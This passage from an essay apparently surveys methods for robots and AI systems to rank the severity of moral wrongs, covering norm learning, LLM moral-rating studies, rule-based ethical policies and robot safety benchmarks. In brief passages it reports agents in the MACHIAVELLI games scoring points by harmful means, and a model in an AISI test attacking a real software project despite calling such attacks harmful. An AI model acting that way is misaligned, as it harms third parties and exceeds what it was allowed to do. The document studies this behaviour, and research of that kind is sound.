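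Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the algorithm on a grid of nine cells. The demonstrator starts in the bottom left corner and has one norm to be in the top left cell and another to avoid the cell in between. If the second norm has less than about 1.8 times the weight of the first, the demonstrator goes straight through the cell it should avoid. At higher weights it takes a short detour, then a longer one, and above 14 times it doesn't try to reach the top left cell.

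In the first three cases, the algorithm found weights that reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, but those weights were sometimes far from the true ones. When the two true weights were equal, the algorithm gave the good cell twice the weight of the bad one, because both sets of weights produce a path straight through the bad cell. In the last case, it wrongly inferred a slight aversion to the good cell and got some of the moves wrong.

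This would be a serious limitation for measuring severity. Suppose a robot watches a hospital porter with a runaway trolley swerve into the cabinet, and the porter's ordinary costs are the same as the robot's: 8 for the cabinet, 5 for the doorway and 2 for the visitor. The robot can infer only that the porter's moral cost for delaying the nurse is more than 3 above the cost for the laptop, and that the moral cost for hitting the visitor is more than 6 above the cost for the laptop. Moral costs of 0 for the laptop, 100 for the nurse and 10 for the visitor would fit equally well, although they make a delay ten times as bad as an injury. More varied demonstrations would narrow this down, as Kasenberg and Scheutz point out, but the most informative demonstrations about grave wrongs are those in which somebody commits one.

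The algorithm also assumes that the demonstrator acts as well as possible by their own norms. Suppose a porter waits patiently behind a slow patient 999 times and shoves them aside once. The algorithm treats both actions as permissible and assigns each a probability of one half, so the single shove counts as much as all the waiting. The best-fitting weights then make shoving no worse than waiting. Because the algorithm doesn't distinguish a lapse from a considered judgement, a robot that learned from people who sometimes behave badly would underestimate how serious their misdeeds are.

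Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that robots could invent dilemmas and pose them to people. The robots wouldn't have to wait for real dilemmas, and people could say what they think is right instead of showing what they do.

### Labelling harm in games

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues used labels for a similar purpose in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), which trained agents in 25 text-based adventure games. Annotators marked events in the games as good or bad, for the player or for others, and graded them from 1 to 3. However, these grades mainly served to score the agents' conduct. In the main method, a separate language model estimated whether an action was immoral. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the agent subtracted a fixed amount from the action's value, so a murder and a petty theft that both crossed the threshold received the same penalty.

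Two years later, Pan, Chan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a much larger collection of games, in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023). Its 134 games contain more than half a million scenes, too many for people to label by hand, so the language model GPT-4 labelled them. Agents trained to collect points often did so by harmful means. Moral instructions or an added penalty reduced the harm but also lowered the agents' scores. Using one model to grade another's conduct has since become common, so it is important to know how well models judge severity.

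### Do language models agree with people?

People and models agree closely on clear cases. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) asked both to rate sentences about 17 actions, from selling fake cancer drugs to donating a kidney to a stranger, on a scale from −10 (very wrong) to 10 (very virtuous). The ratings from three small open models correlated with people's average ratings at 0.91, 0.97 and 0.98. But because the actions range so widely, a model can reach a high correlation by separating the good ones from the bad, even if it orders the bad ones poorly.

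Cho and colleagues also found that moral value affected other ratings. They mentioned a watch or a clock in the background of each action and asked the models how valuable it was. One model's answers correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.24 with the retail prices. If a designer asked such a model for both the laptop's price and the wrongness of destroying it, the price might already include some of the wrongness, and the robot would then count that part twice.

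In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a model's labels for 229 acts with the judgements of three people, on a five-level scale from extreme wrongdoing to extreme virtue. The model's label matched the people's median for 207 acts and was one level away for 21 of the other 22. The agreement is good, but the scale has only two levels for wrongs, ordinary and extreme, so destroying a laptop and delaying a nurse would probably get the same label.

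In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked ten models which of two people was morally better, in 29,134 comparisons. They turned the answers into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to score players by their wins and losses. They first rated people described by one act, then people described by two. The sum of the ratings for single acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings for pairs. But all ten models preferred a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong to a person with two minor virtues, even though the sums were almost equal on average. So adding up scores for single acts somewhat misrepresents these models' overall judgements, as it does with people's judgements of crimes.

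Models can also miss a small change in wording that matters morally. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports people's ratings of someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the researchers changed the wording to "before buying food for their children", the average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32. Ratings by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rose from 3.70 to 3.81. A robot's norms often depend on such details. For example, the same push may injure one patient and save another from a falling lamp.

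### A ranking that depends on which option comes first

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' judgements of wrongness form a ranking. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of violations, each of a different moral principle, such as not hurting people physically or being loyal to one's group. The models had to choose the worse violation. The study used six sets of descriptions, from most to least severe, and each model saw every set in two versions that differed only in which option came first, giving 60 sets of choices.

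If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking can fit its judgements. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable choice in every pair. Every one of those choices had a probability of at least 90% in only 8 sets. Of the 30 pairs of versions, 26 differed in the ranking or in where it failed. For one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one version and the second least serious in the other.

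These comparisons were hard because the violations within a set were similar in severity. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and models that reason before answering might do better. But the hospital robot may face close comparisons too, and its choice should not depend on whether its software lists the doorway before the cabinet.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. Most people in an earlier study also put physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of these models, though, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from single sets. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact, and it is poor evidence that the models weigh moral values. A table of averaged scores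 that people have checked could still be useful to a designer, even if the scores don't reflect values held by any model. Asking a model once, in the middle of an emergency, would be unreliable.

The ratings would also have to be averaged across user identities, because *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) found that two models' ratings depended on the user's identity.

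### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

A correct score affects a robot's behaviour only if the robot gives it enough weight. Language models have no explicit weight that a designer could inspect, so researchers have to compare what the models say with what they do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates three questions about someone who has committed a crime: whether it is right to report them, whether people would, and whether the model itself would. For all three, the models favoured reporting more often as crimes became more severe and less often as the offender became closer, from strangers to family. These results show only what the models say. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The model often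 said that such an attack would be harmful when asked separately, but it still went ahead with it in replays of the test.

### When people disagree or nobody knows

A survey average can hide disagreement among raters. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper part of the scale. Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings, and the raters' own characteristics explained about 2%. For example, people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones.

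Suppose half of a hospital's staff score delaying the nurse at 1 and the other half at 19. The average is 10, the score the robot has been using, but nobody on the staff gave that score. With a weight of 1, the robot would stop in the doorway under the first group's score, since −5 − 1 is better than −9, and destroy the laptop under the second group's. It would also destroy the laptop under the average, which hides the disagreement. A designer who keeps the individual scores can at least see that the staff disagree and ask the hospital to decide.

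Scheutz asks what a robot should do if it doesn't know an action's moral value. The simplest program would treat a missing score as zero, so it would treat every unfamiliar wrong as if it weren't wrong. Hurka discusses a better approach, which he credits to Peter Graham and Andrew Sepielli, that weights each possible degree of seriousness by its probability. For Jill, the physician, drug A is certain to fall short of the best choice by 10, whereas drugs B and C each have an expected shortfall of 100.

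The same method can apply when the facts are clear but the agent is unsure which moral view is correct. Suppose it is 60% confident in a view on which act A is right and act B is a wrong of severity 5, and 40% confident in a view on which A is a wrong of severity 50 and B is right. The expected severity is 0.4 × 50 = 20 for A and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for B, so the agent should do B, even though B is probably wrong. As Hurka notes, this requires comparing seriousness between moral views as well as within one, which is harder. Neither view provides a common scale for comparing its 5 with the other's 50.

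A robot sometimes doesn't need an exact severity score. Suppose the hospital robot's fourth option is to roll to a stop through the chapel, where a family is praying. This has an ordinary cost of 1, but nobody has scored its severity. The chaplain thinks there is an 80% chance that the interruption is a trivial wrong, with a severity of 1, and a 20% chance that it is a serious one, with a severity of 30. The expected severity is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8, so with a weight of 1 the chapel has a utility of −7.8, and the robot chooses it over the laptop at −9. It would make the same choice for any expected severity below 8, so the hospital only has to decide, before the brakes fail, whether interrupting the prayer is worse than 8.

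## Should a robot rank wrongs by explicit rules instead?

Instead of scoring the interrupted prayer, the hospital could write rules that rank wrongs by severity and have the robot reason from them. Scheutz and Malle favour explicit moral reasoning. They argue that when obligations conflict, people look for reasons why it is acceptable to keep one and drop another, and later give the same reasons to anyone who blames them. A total utility doesn't contain such reasons.

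*Feats without Heroes* (2016) also argues that a utility calculation can always include more consequences, and that a robot in an emergency often cannot predict even the immediate ones. A norm such as "keep the patient free of severe pain" still gives the robot some direction.

### A list, a search and an override

Scheutz and Malle made a first change of this kind to DIARC, the software architecture of their robots. A component called the Action Manager carries out scripts, which are sequences of actions that lead to a goal. Each script now comes with a list of impermissible actions, which can vary with the context. The Action Manager checks every action as follows:

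1. If the action is not on the list, the robot performs it.
2. If it is on the list, the Action Manager looks for a permissible alternative, and may ask the robot's planner for a whole new plan.
3. If there is no alternative, it asks a moral reasoner whether to override the prohibition, for example because not performing the action would be morally worse.
4. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, the robot performs the action. Otherwise the script fails.

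An action stays on the list even after an override, and the robot records the alternatives and overrides it considered. It can therefore choose the least bad option without reclassifying that option as permissible.

Scheutz and Malle do not explain how the moral reasoner compares wrongs. This matters for the hospital robot with failing brakes, whose script is to drive on. That would knock the visitor down, and both alternatives are also prohibited. The moral reasoner should refuse to override the prohibition on knocking people down, but then the script fails, and a robot that does nothing rolls into the visitor anyway. The moral reasoner would have to compare all three options, which requires information about how severe each wrong is.

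A second change lets designers list impermissible states as well as actions. It is easier to forbid letting a patient become dehydrated than to list everything that could lead to it. But the robot then has to work out whether a planned state implies a forbidden one, and this reasoning may never finish. Scheutz and Malle had no settled way to limit it.

*Feats without Heroes* suggests that relieving a patient's agony may outweigh the rule about a physician's permission, but leaves the ranking of norms to its users.

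### Landing on the least bad site

Other researchers do specify how to compare wrongs. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) give an unmanned aircraft an ethical policy for selecting plans. They had set out an early version in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. The aircraft normally follows plans that its designers have already checked against the rules of the air. If it has no plan, or its plan fails, a separate planner proposes new ones and labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a rank, and violating a higher-ranked concern is worse.

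The aircraft first compares the worst violation in each plan. If these have the same rank, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank. If the counts are also equal, it moves down to the next rank.

In one case, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three unsafe ones.

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Damaging critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), breaking the 500-feet rule on low flying (2), damaging the aircraft (1) |
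| Field with people in it | Hitting people (5), breaking the 500-feet rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Damaging critical infrastructure (4), breaking the 500-feet rule (2) |

The field with people is the worst option because it is the only one with a rank 5 violation. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has a rank 3 violation, so the aircraft lands on the road.

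In another case, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway, as the hospital robot's do in the corridor. Going straight risks hitting a manned aircraft (rank 4), turning right risks hitting a member of staff (3), and turning left risks hitting the runway lights (2). Either turn may also damage the aircraft (1), and it turns left. Ranking the laptop 1, the nurse 2 and the visitor 3 would similarly be enough to send the hospital robot into the cabinet. The designer would not have to choose a weight, and replacing the wooden cabinet with a steel one would make no difference.

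The order of the remaining plans matters too. When another aircraft approaches head-on and turning right has failed, the first aircraft turns left, which breaks a rule of the air (2). The other aircraft turns the same way, so the plan fails. The first aircraft then returns to base, which risks a collision in the air (4). It chooses this over an emergency landing, which would carry the same risk and also violate two further rules.

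This approach is simple, but Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. A landing that might bruise one person ranks the same as one that might kill ten. The labels also don't distinguish likely violations from unlikely ones. If the hospital robot had only a 0.001 chance of hitting the visitor, it would still destroy the laptop, as it did under strict priority.

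### The smart home that would not evacuate

An explicit policy lets designers prove in advance that the machine will follow it. Dennis and colleagues used model checking, in which a program searches every state that a model of the system can reach. For the head-on case, they proved that whenever the aircraft chooses a plan that violates a concern, every plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took less than half a minute. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis reports that the team also varied the available landing sites and checked that the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was available.

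Such a proof shows that the machine obeys its rules, but the rules may be wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024) give an example in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that nothing bad may be the means to something good.

A fire breaks out in the house at night, and the home has to turn on the lights so that people can see to get out. The designers gave the lights a utility of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a utility of 10. Since the lights are both a bad consequence and a means to the evacuation, the rule forbids the home to evacuate anyone. If the home added the utilities instead, it would get −1 + 10 = 9 and save the people inside.

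The designers had missed this because they did not fully understand the conditions of the principle, and at first they couldn't agree on a solution. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to the evacuation. Experts wrote these rules and still overlooked the problem, which is strong evidence against the view some people hold that it is enough for those affected to read and approve the rules. Dennis and Fisher recommend also checking particular scenarios, such as whether the home evacuates people in every fire, day or night.

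### Grading each duty

*GenEth*, by the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson (2014), describes a program that takes into account the degree of a violation. Every action has a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Ethicists say which of two actions is preferable, and the program learns a general principle from their answers.

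In one case, someone is driving alone towards a bale of hay and starts to brake. The driver cannot change lanes, and if the car brakes suddenly, a vehicle close behind will hit it. The question is whether the car should take over from the driver.

| Duty | Car takes control | Driver keeps control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
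| Keep within the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The ethicists answered that the car should take control. The program starts from the principle that all actions are equally good. It then raises the minimum difference required for each duty, adding alternative clauses where necessary, until the principle covers every answer the ethicists gave and none they rejected.

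The program learned a principle with five clauses from six driving cases. One clause ranks an action above another if it is at least 1 point better at preventing collisions, and a second does the same for preventing harm. A third ranks an action higher if it is at least 1 point better at keeping to the speed limit and no more than 1 point worse at preventing harm. The car may therefore stop an ordinary speeder but not someone rushing a passenger to hospital. The program can explain a decision by citing the clause that applied and the cases behind it.

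Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions from four fields, including medication reminders and search and rescue. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%. One of the five had worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Excluding that person, the answers matched in 95 of 112 instances, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases the program had learned from, so the overall match rate is limited evidence of how well it handles new situations.

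The driving principle goes wrong in some new situations. Suppose one manoeuvre spares a parked car but injures a pedestrian, and another dents the car but spares the pedestrian. The first is 2 points better at preventing collisions, which here means damage to vehicles, and 4 points worse at preventing harm. The first manoeuvre is preferable under the collision clause and the second under the harm clause, so the principle ranks them as equally good. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle.

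They say they chose rules partly because they had already proved that fixed weights on the duties cannot capture how the duties interact. The proof comes from their work on the medical adviser in Anderson et al.'s *MedEthEx*, designed for health care workers facing conflicting duties. But fixed weights work in the driving cases. If preventing harm and staying in lane have a weight of 2 and the other duties a weight of 1, the weighted sum agrees with the ethicists in all six cases. For the bale of hay, it favours taking control by 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 7. For the two manoeuvres, it gives 1 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −6 and spares the pedestrian, which the learned principle does not guarantee. Where a weighted sum fails, a utility function that combines the duties differently may still succeed.

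### Robot constitutions and injury tests

Many recent robots take their rules in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls a set of such rules a constitution. It uses AI models to generate rules from examples of undesirable situations, instead of relying on abstract laws written by hand, and then to amend the rules automatically. The amendments tend to make the rules more general, so they cover more situations, but a general rule such as "avoid harming people" doesn't help a robot choose between two harms.

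The same project introduced a set of safety tests called ASIMOV, and the second version does cover the severity of injuries. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes 319 short scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury and grade its severity. It must then predict how a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would change the risk, and how severe the likely injury would be afterwards.

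GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models in September 2025, named the right injury in 92.3% of scenarios on average and correctly judged whether it was highly severe in 88.7%. The best models did worse on actions, correctly judging the effect on the risk 74% of the time and the severity afterwards 66% of the time. The last figure matters most for a robot choosing between wrongs, because the robot must predict how serious the result of each option will be. If its errors were independent, a model with 66% accuracy would grade all three of the hospital robot's options correctly only 29% of the time, though it might still pick the right option after grading some of them wrongly.

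Real cases may be harder than these, because Jindal and colleagues discarded scenarios on which the five people labelling them disagreed too much. The grades also measure bodily harm rather than the severity of a wrong. Destroying the visitor's laptop or breaking a promise to a patient would count as no injury.

Another part of the test shows that a model can fail to follow a rule it has been given. Jindal and colleagues told models about a robot's physical limits, for example that it cannot lift more than 20 kg, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models pointed to an unsuitable object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Giving them more time to reason reduced the errors. By contrast, Dennis and colleagues could prove that the aircraft obeyed its policy.

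*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, Google DeepMind's newest test, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's body, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when uncertain. The announcement doesn't mention grades of injury. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the new model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. These precautions are sensible when stopping is safe and somebody is there to answer, but the hospital robot cannot stop safely and the elder-care robot could not reach its supervisor.

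### Can rules lead to different choices?

If a set of rules ranks finitely many options completely and consistently, a utility function can always reproduce the ranking. For the aircraft that is low on fuel, we can give every violation a penalty of 10 to the power of its rank, so that rank 4 costs 10,000 and rank 5 costs 100,000:

- Empty public road: −(10,000 + 100) = −10,100
- Field with power lines: −(10,000 + 1,000 + 100 + 10) = −11,110
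- Field with people: −(100,000 + 100) = −100,100

An aircraft that maximizes this function also lands on the road. The penalties reproduce the ranking for any set of plans, as long as no plan has ten or more violations of the same rank. So any advantage of the rules must be something other than the ranking, such as being easier to explain or correct.

Kuipers (2018) writes in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* that rules are simple, clear and easy to explain, but that in practice they always have exceptions and unintended consequences. He recommends combining rules with other approaches, using fast responses to familiar patterns and slower analysis afterwards. A utility calculation too slow for an emergency could still help to judge later whether the quick decision was justified.

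Explicit rules make a robot's choices easier to explain, but the advantage is smaller than it seems. "The road and the field both endanger infrastructure, but the field also has objects on the ground" is a better explanation than "−10,100 is more than −11,110", but a designer who stores the penalties separately can produce the first explanation from a utility function too. Changing a rank from 4 to 5 is also no easier than changing a penalty from 10,000 to 100,000. Changing a rank is much easier, though, than correcting penalties that a program has computed together, such as the simulated merchant's, because there the penalty for one wrong depends on the others.

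Rules have a clearer advantage when the ranking has gaps. Dennis and colleagues give the aircraft a separate policy for each context, such as taxiing or landing, and assume that contexts never overlap. If two did overlap, one policy might rank violation A below violation B and the other might rank A below violation C, but neither would compare B with C. A program that works with the rankings can detect this gap and ask a person. A utility function has to assign numbers to B and C, so it either ties them or puts them in an order that nobody chose.

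Being unable to rank two wrongs is different from judging them equally bad. Suppose the hospital cannot say whether interrupting a prayer is worse than breaking a promise to a patient. If the two were equally bad, making the interruption one second shorter would make it the lesser wrong. If the hospital still couldn't rank them, no pair of numbers would represent its view, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

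Some systems accept such gaps. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) uses a principle like the Andersons', which for some pairs of actions gives no ethical justification for preferring one to the other. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. A robot that has time to wait can follow this advice, but the hospital robot will hit the visitor if it doesn't decide.

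### Norms that do not fit together

Scheutz and Malle could object that the comparison assumes human norms are more orderly than they are. They describe these norms as a "partially inconsistent network of obligations of different priorities and strengths". If they are right, no utility function can represent everything people believe about right and wrong.

How far this supports explicit rules depends on where the inconsistency comes from. Some inconsistencies disappear when the situation is described more fully. People may judge waking a patient to be worse than delaying a nurse in one conversation and less bad in another because they are thinking of night in the first and day in the second. A utility function can account for this difference by including the time of day. Other inconsistencies are mistakes that nobody would want a robot to copy, such as the language models' rankings that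 changed with the order of the options.

In the remaining conflicts, where people stand by both norms, an explicit system can keep both, act on one and record that it has violated the other, as the Action Manager does after an override. The system needs a logic that tolerates contradictions, and it still needs a way to decide which norm to violate. The objection therefore supports using explicit rules to store norms and account for violations, but it doesn't provide a way to compare how serious those violations are.

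### How people judge a robot that calculates

People may care how a robot reaches its decision as well as what it decides. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) had 30 students talk with a robotic head called Immanuel, which an experimenter secretly controlled. Immanuel described four dilemmas that its robot "colleagues" had faced and what each had decided. The students then rated how much blame each colleague deserved. The table gives the median ratings, where 0 means no blame.

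| Dilemma | Choice classed as utilitarian | Blame | Other choice | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An elderly man refuses to exercise | Lie to motivate him | 35 | Do not lie | 10 |
| A child wants to see a film that the parent has forbidden | Allow it | 80 | Forbid it | 0 |
| A cashier gives €10 too much change | Donate it to an orphanage | 70 | Give it back | 0 |
| A runaway train will kill four miners | Divert it, killing one | 30 | Do not divert it | 50 |

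Wächter and Lindner added up the ratings for three imaginary robots. A utilitarian robot received 215 points of blame, a robot following rules such as "do not lie" received 60, and one following a ranking of values received 40. They conclude that rules or values may suit companion robots better than utilitarian calculation.

The study offers little support for this conclusion. The students judged the choices, and nobody told them that a robot had calculated anything. Wächter and Lindner themselves assigned the choices to ethical theories, and some of these assignments are doubtful. A utilitarian might well return the missing €10, because the cashier has to make it up personally, and might also respect the parent's wishes in order to preserve trust. With these two changes, the utilitarian robot's total falls from 215 to 65, almost the same as the rule-following robot's. The value-based robot's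 low score is unsurprising, because Wächter and Lindner derived its ranking from the same ratings and resolved its ties in favour of the less blamed choice.

Only the differences for the film and the change were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Wächter and Lindner also acknowledge that the dilemmas differed in several ways at once, such as how many people they affected and how close the robot was to those people.

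The students' reasons suggest they accept calculation in some situations. In the train case, they mainly compared the number of deaths, a reason that came up thirteen times, and 24 of the 30 students wanted the robot to divert the train. In the film case, the most common reason was that one should follow instructions, and nobody mentioned the child's enjoyment.

Earlier experiments that Wächter and Lindner review suggest that a robot's appearance and manner also affect how much people blame it. In an online study led by Malle, people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for leaving a train on its course than for diverting it, while they blamed humans and humanoid robots more for diverting it. In another study, participants who did not already know the trolley dilemma blamed a robot more when it sounded uncertain about its decision. A robot that reports a gap in its rules may therefore attract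 more blame than one that hides the gap by assigning a number.
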